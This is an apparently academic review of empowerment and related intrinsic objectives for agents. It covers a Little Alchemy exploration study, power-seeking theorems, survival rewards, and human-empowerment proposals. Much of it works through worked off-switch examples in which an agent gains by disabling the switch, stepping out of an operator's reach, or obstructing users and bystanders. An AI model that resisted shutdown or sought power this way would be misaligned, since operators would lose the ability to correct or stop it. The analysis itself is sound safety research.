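People often explore without being paid, so their behaviour offers another kind of evidence. Brändle, Stocks and colleagues (2023), in *Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game*, studied Little Alchemy 2. Players start with water, fire, earth and air and combine two elements at a time. Fire and earth make lava, for example, and after many steps a player can make a human. There are 720 elements, and only 3,452 of the 259,560 possible combinations produce anything. The data cover 29,493 players and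 4,691,033 attempts. The average player made 158 attempts and ended with 51 elements.

Empowerment here means the number of different elements that a new element can help to make. "Human" can help to make 83 others and "alien" only one, so making a human is more empowering. This count is not a channel capacity, but both express the idea of keeping options open. Players don't know the game's rules, so Brändle and colleagues approximated their intuitions with neural networks that used the meanings of the elements' names to predict which combinations work and what they make.

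They compared each combination a player tried with a random one the player could have tried, and fitted a regression to see which features predicted the choice. The main alternative to empowerment was uncertainty, a preference for elements the player had seldom used. They also tested recency, a preference for elements just used, and success, a preference for combinations likely to make something. A larger coefficient means a stronger association with the choice.

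| Predictor | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Empowerment, fitted together with uncertainty | 0.38 |
| Uncertainty, fitted together with empowerment | 0.22 |
| Recency | 1.76 |
| Empowerment, with recency also in the model | 0.40 |
| Empowerment, when both combinations succeed or both fail | 0.08 |

Recency had by far the largest coefficient, partly because the game leaves unsuccessful elements in the play area, but adding it did not weaken the effect of empowerment. Success is a more serious alternative explanation, since a combination must make something to be empowering. The last row removes the influence of success by pairing successes with successes and failures with failures. The empowerment coefficient is then much smaller, though it is not strictly comparable with the earlier one because it uses the game's true rules instead of the approximated intuitions. With so many attempts, even a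 small effect is statistically clear. People do seem to care what an element leads to, but much of their apparent wish for empowerment is a wish for the next combination to work.

Two smaller experiments show that players rely on what the elements mean. In one, 97 people played a simplified version with ordinary names and pictures, and the coefficient for empowerment was 0.30. In the other, 98 people played with the same rules but scrambled pictures and invented names, and the coefficient was −0.05. Players who did not know which elements lead to which others could not pursue empowerment even if they wanted to. Both groups earned money for new elements, so this comparison does not show whether players would seek empowerment without a reward.

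Even the unpaid players may have had a goal, such as completing the collection. A player with that goal has good reason to make the most productive elements first, and so would make much the same choices as an empowerment maximiser. Brändle and colleagues acknowledge that players may set themselves goals and leave that possibility for later work.

The study measured which options people tried, so it belongs with the research on variety. It provides little evidence about staying alive because players of Little Alchemy keep every element they make, lose only one attempt when a combination fails, and can't make a move that ends the game. An empowerment maximiser is supposed to avoid death because death takes away its options, but in this game options can only grow. A version in which some combinations destroyed elements, or permanently wiped out the whole inventory, would show how much risk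 players accept for a productive new element and whether they become more cautious as they have more to lose.

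## Consequences for designing intrinsic objectives

In Little Alchemy a player's options can only grow, but most machines have an off switch that removes all their options at once. An empowerment maximiser therefore has a reason to keep people away from that switch.

### The off switch

Suppose a robot can move to any of eight rooms at each step, and its model treats "off" as a state that no action can leave. Its empowerment is 3 bits while it is running and zero when it is off. The robot will step out of reach if it foresees an operator pressing the switch and is able to move away in time. The calculation does not distinguish the operator from the lava in the block-building experiments of Salge and colleagues.

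Self-preservation is therefore part of this agent's objective, whereas for most agents it would be a means to some other goal. An empowerment maximiser never finishes. By contrast, a robot that receives a single reward for delivering coffee has a reason to stay on only until it has delivered the coffee, after which running and stopping are worth the same.

Even an unlikely shutdown lowers empowerment. If the operator will press the switch with probability h whatever the robot does, the robot's one-step empowerment is (1 − h) × 3 bits. At h = 0.1 that is 2.7 bits, so the robot would gain 0.3 bits by disabling the switch. It would even give up one of its eight rooms to do so, since seven rooms would still give it log₂ 7, or 2.81 bits. If h were below about 6 per cent, losing the room would lower empowerment more than the risk of shutdown does, and the robot would leave the switch alone.

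The switch lowers the robot's score because somebody else controls it. If only the robot could press it, "off" would count as a ninth reachable outcome and raise the score from 3 to 3.17 bits. The greedy robot would never press the switch, but it would choose to control it rather than destroy it.

Operators often switch a machine off temporarily, and whether the agent can tell this from death depends on its horizon. Suppose a robot in a long corridor can stay still or move one cell left or right at each step. Over n steps it can reach 2n + 1 cells. If an operator has just switched it off for eight steps, its first eight commands do nothing, and only the remaining n − 8 can move it.

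| Horizon | Running | Off for the next 8 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | 3.46 bits | 0 bits |
| 8 steps | 4.09 bits | 0 bits |
| 10 steps | 4.39 bits | 2.32 bits |
| 100 steps | 7.65 bits | 7.53 bits |

With a horizon of eight steps or fewer, routine maintenance scores the same as destruction. A longer horizon reduces the objection but doesn't remove it. If the maintenance fitted a motor that let the robot move either one or two cells per step, the 100-step score would be 8.53 bits, and the robot would go to the workshop by itself. A far-sighted empowerment maximiser therefore seeks a shutdown that will leave it more capable, but it resists one that will leave it less capable, which is usually the kind an operator wants after losing trust in a machine.

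The designer could replace the off state's empowerment score with the score the agent would have had if it had kept running. The agent would then have no reason to resist shutdown, but it would also have no reason to prevent an accidental one or to keep the switch working. The change also introduces a designer's preference about one state, which an intrinsic objective was supposed to make unnecessary.

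### Power-seeking in agents with ordinary rewards

Agents with ordinary rewards may also resist shutdown, because most goals are easier to reach while running. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned this intuition into theorems. They define the power of a state as the agent's average ability to collect reward from it, over many possible reward functions R:

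POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over R of [ V*(s) − R(s) ]

V*(s) is the largest total discounted reward the agent could collect from s if R were its reward function. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent has no control over where it starts, and the factor in front converts the total into an amount per step.

Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in a dead state has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one draw, although its empowerment is zero. An agent that can choose between two states and remain in either has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws. With k such states, POWER is k/(k + 1), which levels off as k grows, while empowerment rises by one bit each time k doubles.

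The main result about shutdown applies to agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future. If such an agent could instead stay for ever in any of nine other states, and rewards are random as before, the off state is the best place to end up for only one reward function in ten. Turner and colleagues prove a more general version that does not assume random rewards. If the rewards in any reward function are shuffled among the states in every possible way, at least as many of the shuffled versions favour ending up outside the off state as in it. Their example is Pac-Man without its usual score. A ghost that catches the player ends the game in a single frozen state, while staying alive keeps thousands of others available, so most reward functions make it optimal to avoid the ghost.

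The theorems cover most reward functions, not all, and designers do not choose reward functions at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this, but add that it may be hard to write down a reward that avoids the bad incentives. Their theorems also assume a finite, fully observable world and an optimal policy, and learned policies are rarely optimal. They show that even an optimal agent may pass up power, using a small example in which the action that leads to more POWER (3/4 against 2/3) is optimal for only a third of reward functions. They conjecture, but have not proved, that optimal agents would gather resources at other agents' expense. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) drops the requirement of optimality and derives similar tendencies for a wide range of decision procedures whose choices one can redirect by changing a parameter, including any that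 depend only on the expected utility of outcomes.

Shutdown is a harder problem for the operator of an empowerment maximiser. A designer who uses ordinary rewards can look for a reward function that doesn't favour staying on, such as one that rewards switching off on request. Pure empowerment leaves no reward function to choose, and the off state has the lowest score whatever the task.

The two objectives also create different incentives around temporary shutdowns. An empowerment maximiser with a five-step horizon resists an outage whether it lasts eight steps or eight thousand. An agent that maximises its long-run average reward loses nothing from either outage, as long as it can afterwards reach all the same states, so under the theorems it has no reason to resist.

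In the appendix to their paper, Turner and colleagues criticise empowerment for depending on an arbitrary horizon. Suppose an agent starts in a hall with two side rooms that lead only back to the hall, and it must move at every step. Its empowerment is 1 bit over an odd number of steps, because it can end in either room, and 0 bits over an even number, because it must end in the hall. With an even horizon, this healthy agent therefore scores the same as a dead one. The long-run POWER of the hall is 7/12, above the 1/2 of a dead state, which seems a better assessment.

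Empowerment also measures only the agent's control over the state at the end of the horizon, not whether it could choose the states along the way independently of the final one. Turner and colleagues allow that measuring the channel from actions to whole trajectories could fix this. Their own measure, POWER, needs a distribution of possible goals instead of a horizon, and its results depend on that distribution. If the only goal in it were being off, the off state would have the highest POWER.

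### Does a universal agent maximise empowerment?

Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, make a much larger claim than Turner and colleagues. They study Self-AIXI, a version of the idealised agent AIXI that learns to predict its own actions instead of planning over every possible future. They argue that such an agent seeks power both as a means to reward and as a direct result of maximising empowerment.

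Their argument rests on an identity of the form

variational empowerment = empowerment − gap

The gap measures how far the agent's prediction of its own behaviour is from the optimal policy. The gap shrinks to zero as the agent learns, and Hayashi and Takahashi conclude from this that variational empowerment has reached its maximum.

But closing the gap makes the estimate accurate without moving the agent to states where the true value is higher. An agent in the sealed cell could predict itself perfectly and still have zero empowerment. The title's claim is also hard to reconcile with the theorem by Martin and colleagues that AIXI, when it knows its environment and its rewards are always negative, takes an action leading to certain death whenever one is available. That agent is as universal as any other, yet it chooses the state with the least possible empowerment.

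A narrower claim is still true. If two regions offer equal reward but the second allows more control, an agent with only the reward may be indifferent, while an agent with an empowerment bonus chooses the second. Engineers add such bonuses to make learning agents explore. Hayashi and Takahashi are right that this gives a capable agent a second reason to gather influence, and that a harmless-looking goal such as scientific curiosity would not cancel that reason. However, they report no experiments, and they assume unlimited computing power and an agent whose hypotheses already include the true environment.

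### Rewarding survival directly

If the aim is an agent that stays alive, the designer can simply ask for that. Yoshida (2016), in *On Reward Function for Survival*, objects that researchers usually invent survival rewards by hand, with no guarantee that they produce survival. He derives one from the probability of staying alive:

rₜ = ln P(alive at step t + 1 | sₜ)

The chance of surviving a whole path is the product of the chances of surviving each step. Taking the logarithm turns that product into a sum, and reinforcement learning algorithms maximise a sum of rewards. Three steps with a 90 per cent chance each give a 73 per cent chance overall and a total reward of 3 × ln 0.9, or −0.32.

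The reward averages logarithms over the paths an agent might take, and Yoshida proves that this average is a lower bound on the logarithm of the true chance of survival. Maximising the reward can therefore favour a choice with a lower chance of survival. Suppose a mountain route gives a 50 per cent chance of survival in any conditions, while a river crossing gives 100 per cent if the water is low and 10 per cent if it is high, with both levels equally likely. The river gives the higher chance overall, at 55 per cent, but its average reward is −1.15 and the mountain route's is −0.69, so an agent trained on this reward takes the mountain route. The reward overweights the worst cases, which some designers may want.

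Yoshida tested the reward in a three-by-three grid containing two objects. One recharges the agent's battery by 5 points, and eating the other halves its chance of surviving the step. The battery loses 1 point per step. He set the chance of surviving at battery level E to exp(−(E − 60)²/1000), which is 1 at a level of 60, about 0.90 at 50 and 0.20 at a full 100. He reports that the agent learned to survive. Taking the logarithm, as the derivation requires, makes the battery's part of the reward −(E − 60)²/1000, which is a penalty for moving away from 60. The designer therefore still has to specify what endangers the agent.

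Yoshida sums the reward over a fixed number of steps. Because the reward is never positive, ending the sum at death instead could make an early death attractive to the agent, as it does for AIXI with negative rewards.

An explicit reward has one clear advantage over empowerment, because it lets the designer distinguish "off" from "dead". If an inactive robot with a charged battery counts as certain to survive, being off earns the maximum reward of zero, and the robot has no reason to avoid the switch. It may even have a reason to press it, since a robot with its battery frozen at 60 earns the maximum for ever. If the designer instead counts an inactive robot as almost certainly dead, the robot again has a reason to resist being switched off. The explicit reward also gives the agent no reason to leave the safe cell with a single action, which empowerment scores at zero, even though the agent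 does no work there.

### Empowerment with a task attached

Maximising empowerment does not obviously make an agent more useful. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* warns that such an agent may become fixated on a switch with many settings, because the switch is easy to control and responds predictably. A dial that an agent could set to any of 1,024 positions in one step would give it 10 bits of empowerment, while a choice of eight rooms full of things to do would give it only 3 bits. The paper compares this fixation to computer game addiction and suggests that probably no change to the agent could cure it.

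Giving the agent a task limits the problem. Catenacci Volpi and Polani, in *Goal-Directed Empowerment*, keep the channel capacity but allow only mixes of action sequences that serve a stated goal well enough:

C(s) = max over p(a) of I(S′; A | s), subject to average Q(s, a) ≥ Q̄

Here a is a sequence of actions and S′ is the state at the end of the horizon. Q(s, a) is the expected total reward if the agent carries out a and acts optimally afterwards, and Q̄ is the required standard. The designer sets a separate standard for each state because the achievable reward and the available options vary.

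Suppose four exits lead to four places, two worth 10 points to the task and two worth nothing. If the agent must average at least 5 points, it can use all four exits equally and has its full 2 bits of empowerment. If it must average 10, it can use only the two good exits and has 1 bit. If it must average 9, it can use the worthless exits a tenth of the time and has 1.47 bits. The drop from 2 bits is the empowerment the agent loses by committing to the task, and measuring that loss is one of the paper's aims. Catenacci Volpi and Polani think the opposite trade, giving up some reward to keep options open, makes sense mainly when goals change often and without warning.

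The standard applies to the average, so it allows an occasional disaster. If one of the two worthless exits were a cliff, an agent that drew its routes from the mix for a standard of 9 would go over it one time in twenty. Scoring the cliff at −1,000 instead of zero would force that share below one in a thousand, but the designer would then be specifying survival as part of the task.

Catenacci Volpi and Polani accept that explicit goals are necessary. They write that survival imposes activities on organisms that "cannot be expressed through empowerment maximization". Elsewhere in the paper they repeat the familiar claim that an agent maximising its empowerment aims at self-preservation. The two statements are compatible if the second covers only hazards that affect the agent's empowerment within the horizon. An animal that must eat today to be alive next month would then need an explicit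 goal to eat if its horizon is shorter than a month.

The same device could make an agent accept shutdown. If the task reward heavily penalises blocking the switch, sequences that block it will rarely meet the standard, however many options they preserve. The empowerment term still favours blocking the switch, so this works only if the penalty is large enough and the standard strict enough. The method also needs the optimal task values in advance, and it was studied in small grid worlds where the agent sees everything.

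### Valuing the change in empowerment

*Reward is not Necessary* (Ringstrom, 2022) builds survival into the agent's body instead of its task. The self-preserving agent has internal states, such as energy, and falls into an absorbing state if it fails to complete the goals that sustain it. It plans by solving equations that predict, for each goal, the state and time at which it will achieve that goal. It can use the same method to forecast how its internal states will change along the way.

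It then chooses goals by what Ringstrom calls valence, the change in empowerment that a plan produces. Written loosely,

valence(plan) = empowerment after the plan − empowerment before it

*A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) illustrates the idea with a key. The key's value at each location is the empowerment there with the key minus the empowerment there without it. The paper argues that this also gives a reason for pursuing a goal, whereas an ordinary reward function only assigns points to outcomes.

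The subtraction doesn't change which plan the agent chooses from a given starting point. The "before" term is the same for every plan, so the plan with the largest gain is also the one with the highest final empowerment. Any improvement over the greedy rule comes from planning, which lets the agent evaluate distant outcomes, and from including energy in its state. The agent would still drown if its plan ended inside the flooding room and the horizon from there ended before the flood, because it would record the plan as a gain.

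Valence also makes the loss from dying depend on how much empowerment the agent has left. A healthy agent with 3 bits loses all 3 if its plan ends in death, while an agent with only 0.1 bits loses 0.1. Death is still not attractive to the weaker agent, because zero is the lowest empowerment a plan can end with. A permanent shutdown produces the same loss, so this agent resists shutdown as the greedy one does.

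Ringstrom presents the agent as a proof of principle that self-preservation needs no reward signal. The agent can carry money or energy from one task to the next and use it for goals that did not exist when it earned it, which agents with fixed rewards do awkwardly. A forum post about the paper, also titled *Reward is not necessary*, takes the agent as a refutation of the view that maximising expected utility is the limit towards which capable agents tend. But an agent that picks the plan with the greatest valence is still maximising a quantity. The result shows that this quantity need not be a sum of rewards attached to states, which is interesting but does not refute the view. A designer also has to specify the agent's physiology, including the conditions under which it dies.

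### Protecting human influence instead

All the objectives discussed so far concern the agent's own survival or options. Other proposals would have the agent protect people's influence.

Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, start from Isaac Asimov's fictional rules for robots. A robot must not harm people or let them come to harm. It must obey orders unless they conflict with the first rule, and protect itself unless that conflicts with either. Salge and Polani argue that no robot can apply these rules as written, because even lawyers disagree about what counts as harm. They propose replacing them with versions of empowerment that cover self-preservation, protection of a human partner and responsiveness to that person's actions. A robot that keeps a person's empowerment high will avoid injuring or trapping them, without needing a definition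 of injury. They do not claim that this is a complete ethics for robots.

They also criticise the kill switch. Stopping a robot at once can do harm if it is performing a vital function, or if safety requires it to act. That is a fair objection to using an emergency stop as the only safety measure, but it does not show that the robot should have a say in whether people use the stop.

A weighted sum doesn't rank its terms, whereas Asimov's rules always put obedience above self-preservation. With the weights from the 2016 game companion, 0.5 for the human's empowerment and 0.2 for its own, a robot with 3 bits of empowerment would count its shutdown as a loss of 0.6. It would accept shutdown only if this raised the human's empowerment by at least 1.2 bits, which means more than doubling the human's options. Ranking the terms, or setting the robot's own weight to zero, would avoid this problem.

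Cannell takes the second course in the online essay *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*. He starts from the idea that almost any long-term goal makes power useful, and infers that a safe AI does not need a detailed model of human values. "It simply needs to empower us." His main argument is that at least one of four statements must be true:

- the pursuit of power is not useful for most goals in realistic worlds;
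- approximate empowerment is not a useful drive for general AI;
- general AI will not learn models of itself and others;
- a selfish AI and an altruistic one differ only in whose empowerment they maximise.

Cannell finds the first three implausible and accepts the last. He concludes that most technical objections to a human-empowering AI apply equally to a self-empowering one, so if the measure is too flawed to use, nobody will be able to build the dangerous version either.

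That symmetry seems doubtful. A crude measure of its own influence may be enough for a machine to gather resources and avoid shutdown, and errors in that measure mainly harm the machine. If the measure of human influence is crude, the machine can injure the people it is supposed to help. For example, if a patient were about to be anaesthetised, an assistant with a ten-minute horizon would predict that the patient's empowerment would fall to zero, and would have a reason to stop the anaesthetist. A machine also tests its own actuators constantly, but it can only infer what a person is able to do.

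Cannell himself raises several difficulties. Anyone who typed the right string of characters could take control of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency, so if channel capacity is calculated over every possible action sequence, that money counts as already within the agent's reach. An agent measured by what it can sense could score highly by standing in front of a mirror. An agent whose model places it outside the world may not account for the possibility that somebody will unplug the wire that carries its actions. Cannell sets these problems aside because he expects any capable system to need solutions to them. Solving the unplugging problem means building an agent that understands its own off switch.

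He also cites an experiment by Franzmeyer and colleagues in which an assistant tries to keep another agent's choices open without knowing its goal. With a long planning horizon, the assistant opened a door and moved aside so that the other agent could reach a reward at the end of a tunnel. With a shorter one, it blocked the tunnel, because an agent inside it has few immediate choices. An assistant might similarly obstruct a human user who wanted to make a binding promise or move to a remote village. Cannell replies that the human values which depart most from empowerment are also the most likely to change over time. That may be true over centuries, but it doesn't help a user whom the assistant is obstructing now.

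### A measure built on goals

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, keep the aim but drop channel capacity as the measure of empowerment. They argue that it has no clear interpretation in terms of people's ability to achieve goals, ignores the limits of human reasoning, and provides no way to combine the empowerment of several people.

They start instead with capability, C(g), the discounted probability that a person would attain goal g, given a model of how people with that goal behave. A person's individual power is then

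I = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ

where the sum runs over all the goals the person might have. The machine never tries to guess which of them the person actually holds. If someone can attain any one of k goals for certain, I is log₂ k, the same as empowerment.

The exponent ζ controls how much reliability matters, and Heitzig and Potham suggest setting it to 2. Two goals that can each be reached with certainty are then worth 1 bit, while four goals with a 50 per cent chance each are worth log₂(4 × 0.5²), or zero. With ζ at 1, both sets would be worth 1 bit. On the less slippery floor, where an agent leaves by the exit it aimed for 70 per cent of the time, empowerment was 0.64 bits. If the four destinations are the goals and discounting is negligible, individual power there is 0.97 bits with ζ at 2 and 1.49 bits with ζ at 1. Heitzig and Potham prove that, for a fully rational person making a single choice,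 individual power with ζ at 1 is never below the channel capacity.

The relation can fail when people are not fully rational, and the new measure is most useful in those cases. For example, if the owner of a safe with a million possible combinations has forgotten the right one, channel capacity still counts the open safe as a reachable outcome. The new measure uses a model of the owner's behaviour, which gives a one-in-a-million probability of opening the safe at the first attempt, so that outcome adds almost nothing. The measure also handles Cannell's cryptocurrency example, which poses the same problem.

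To combine people, Heitzig and Potham use

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

with the sum over everyone affected. With ξ at 1, two people with 3 bits each give P = 2. If one has 5 bits and the other 1, the total number of bits is unchanged but P falls to 0.91. A machine guided by this formula has a strong reason to help whoever has least, and adding an all-powerful person to the population changes nothing. A further formula combines P over future times and over uncertain outcomes.

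Heitzig and Potham argue that obedience, acceptance of correction and caution about irreversible changes all follow from this one objective. The off switch shows how this could work. Suppose a person can bring about any of eight outcomes with the robot running, and four of them without it. If the person can turn the robot off, they can attain twelve combinations of outcome and robot state (on or off), worth log₂ 12, or 3.58 bits. If the robot blocks the switch, only eight remain, worth 3 bits, so in this example the robot has a reason to leave the switch working.

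The robot still has no reason to prefer that the switch be pressed, which would leave the person with four outcomes and 2 bits. If it predicts that somebody will press the switch and that many other people depend on its help, its objective may favour preventing the press for those people's sake. Heitzig and Potham list self-protection among the behaviours they expect. Self-preservation remains in this design, but again as a means to human power, which is an improvement on having it in the objective.

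The paper is theoretical and leaves large-scale estimation and tests to a companion paper. The machine needs a model of how people with each possible goal behave, and the designer has to choose the set of goals and several parameters. For simplicity, the theory also assumes a finite world that never returns to an earlier state.

### Empowering one person at another's expense

An assistant that serves one person can reduce what others are able to do, even if it has no information about them. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a scheduling assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager, until other employees can no longer arrange their own work.

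They measure the damage to a bystander by comparing the trained assistant with a reference assistant that acts at random:

D = J(reference) − J(trained)

J is the discounted sum of the bystander's effective empowerment over an episode. Effective empowerment depends on how the bystander actually behaves. If D is positive, the trained assistant has disempowered the bystander.

Yang and colleagues prove a condition under which this must happen. A trade-off here is an action that raises the user's long-run empowerment and reduces the bystander's by at least δ. If the assistant takes η more trade-offs than the reference does, after discounting, and the bystander gains at most ε from everything else, then the bystander loses overall whenever ηδ exceeds ε. For example, if ten extra trade-offs each make the bystander lose 0.2 bits, the total loss is 2 bits, which gains of 1.5 bits elsewhere cannot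 offset. The theorem does little more than add up gains and losses, but it identifies the quantities an auditor would have to measure.

The experiments used grid worlds with walls, boxes, a user, a bystander and an assistant. The user and the bystander walk to goals, which reappear elsewhere when reached. The assistant learns to maximise the user's empowerment by moving boxes, in some versions by pushing and pulling them and in others from anywhere on the grid. The bystander lost empowerment in between 27 and 96 per cent of the randomly generated worlds, depending on the conditions. These figures count any loss, however small, and don't measure its size.

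A more capable assistant did not always do more harm, and different objectives led to very different rates of harm in the same layouts. The harm therefore depends in large part on the objective. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* raises the related concern that when other agents behave submissively, the world becomes more predictable and an agent maximising its own empowerment can keep a high score.

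Including the bystander in the sum, as Heitzig and Potham's formula does, removes the blind spot for everyone the designer remembers to include. An assistant trained only on its user's empowerment also gives no weight to a bystander's ability to turn it off.

### The options compared

The table compares the designs on four questions that a builder is likely to ask. Where there is no relevant experiment, the answer follows from the formula.

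| Objective | Survives foreseeable hazards? | Does useful work? | Accepts shutdown? | What must the designer still specify? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own empowerment alone | Often, within its horizon, unless a riskier option scores higher or every option scores zero | Only if useful states happen to offer many options | No, unless it expects to restart within its horizon with at least as many options | States, sensors, actions, horizon, noise, and what counts as dead |
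| Survival reward (Yoshida) | Yes, if the stated dangers are the real ones and it learns well | Only its own upkeep | Yes, if the designer scores "off" as alive | The chance of survival in every state |
| Goal-directed empowerment (Catenacci Volpi and Polani) | Reliably only if the task reward penalises death | Yes, to the chosen standard | Only if the task reward penalises resistance heavily enough | The task reward, a standard for each state, and the horizon |
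| Change in empowerment (Ringstrom) | By design, including hunger, if its plans and horizon reach far enough | Only tasks that increase its options | No | The body's needs, the possible goals, and the conditions for death |
| A person's empowerment (Salge and Polani; Cannell) | When its survival helps that person, or when its own empowerment also has weight | Keeps options open, which may obstruct what the person wants | It has a reason to keep the switch working, but may resist its use | Whose empowerment counts, what they can do and sense, the horizon, and any weights |
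| Shared human power (Heitzig and Potham) | When its survival increases human power | Helps with many possible goals, especially for those with least power | Its authors expect so, but it may resist if others depend on it | Possible goals, a model of human behaviour, who counts, and several parameters |
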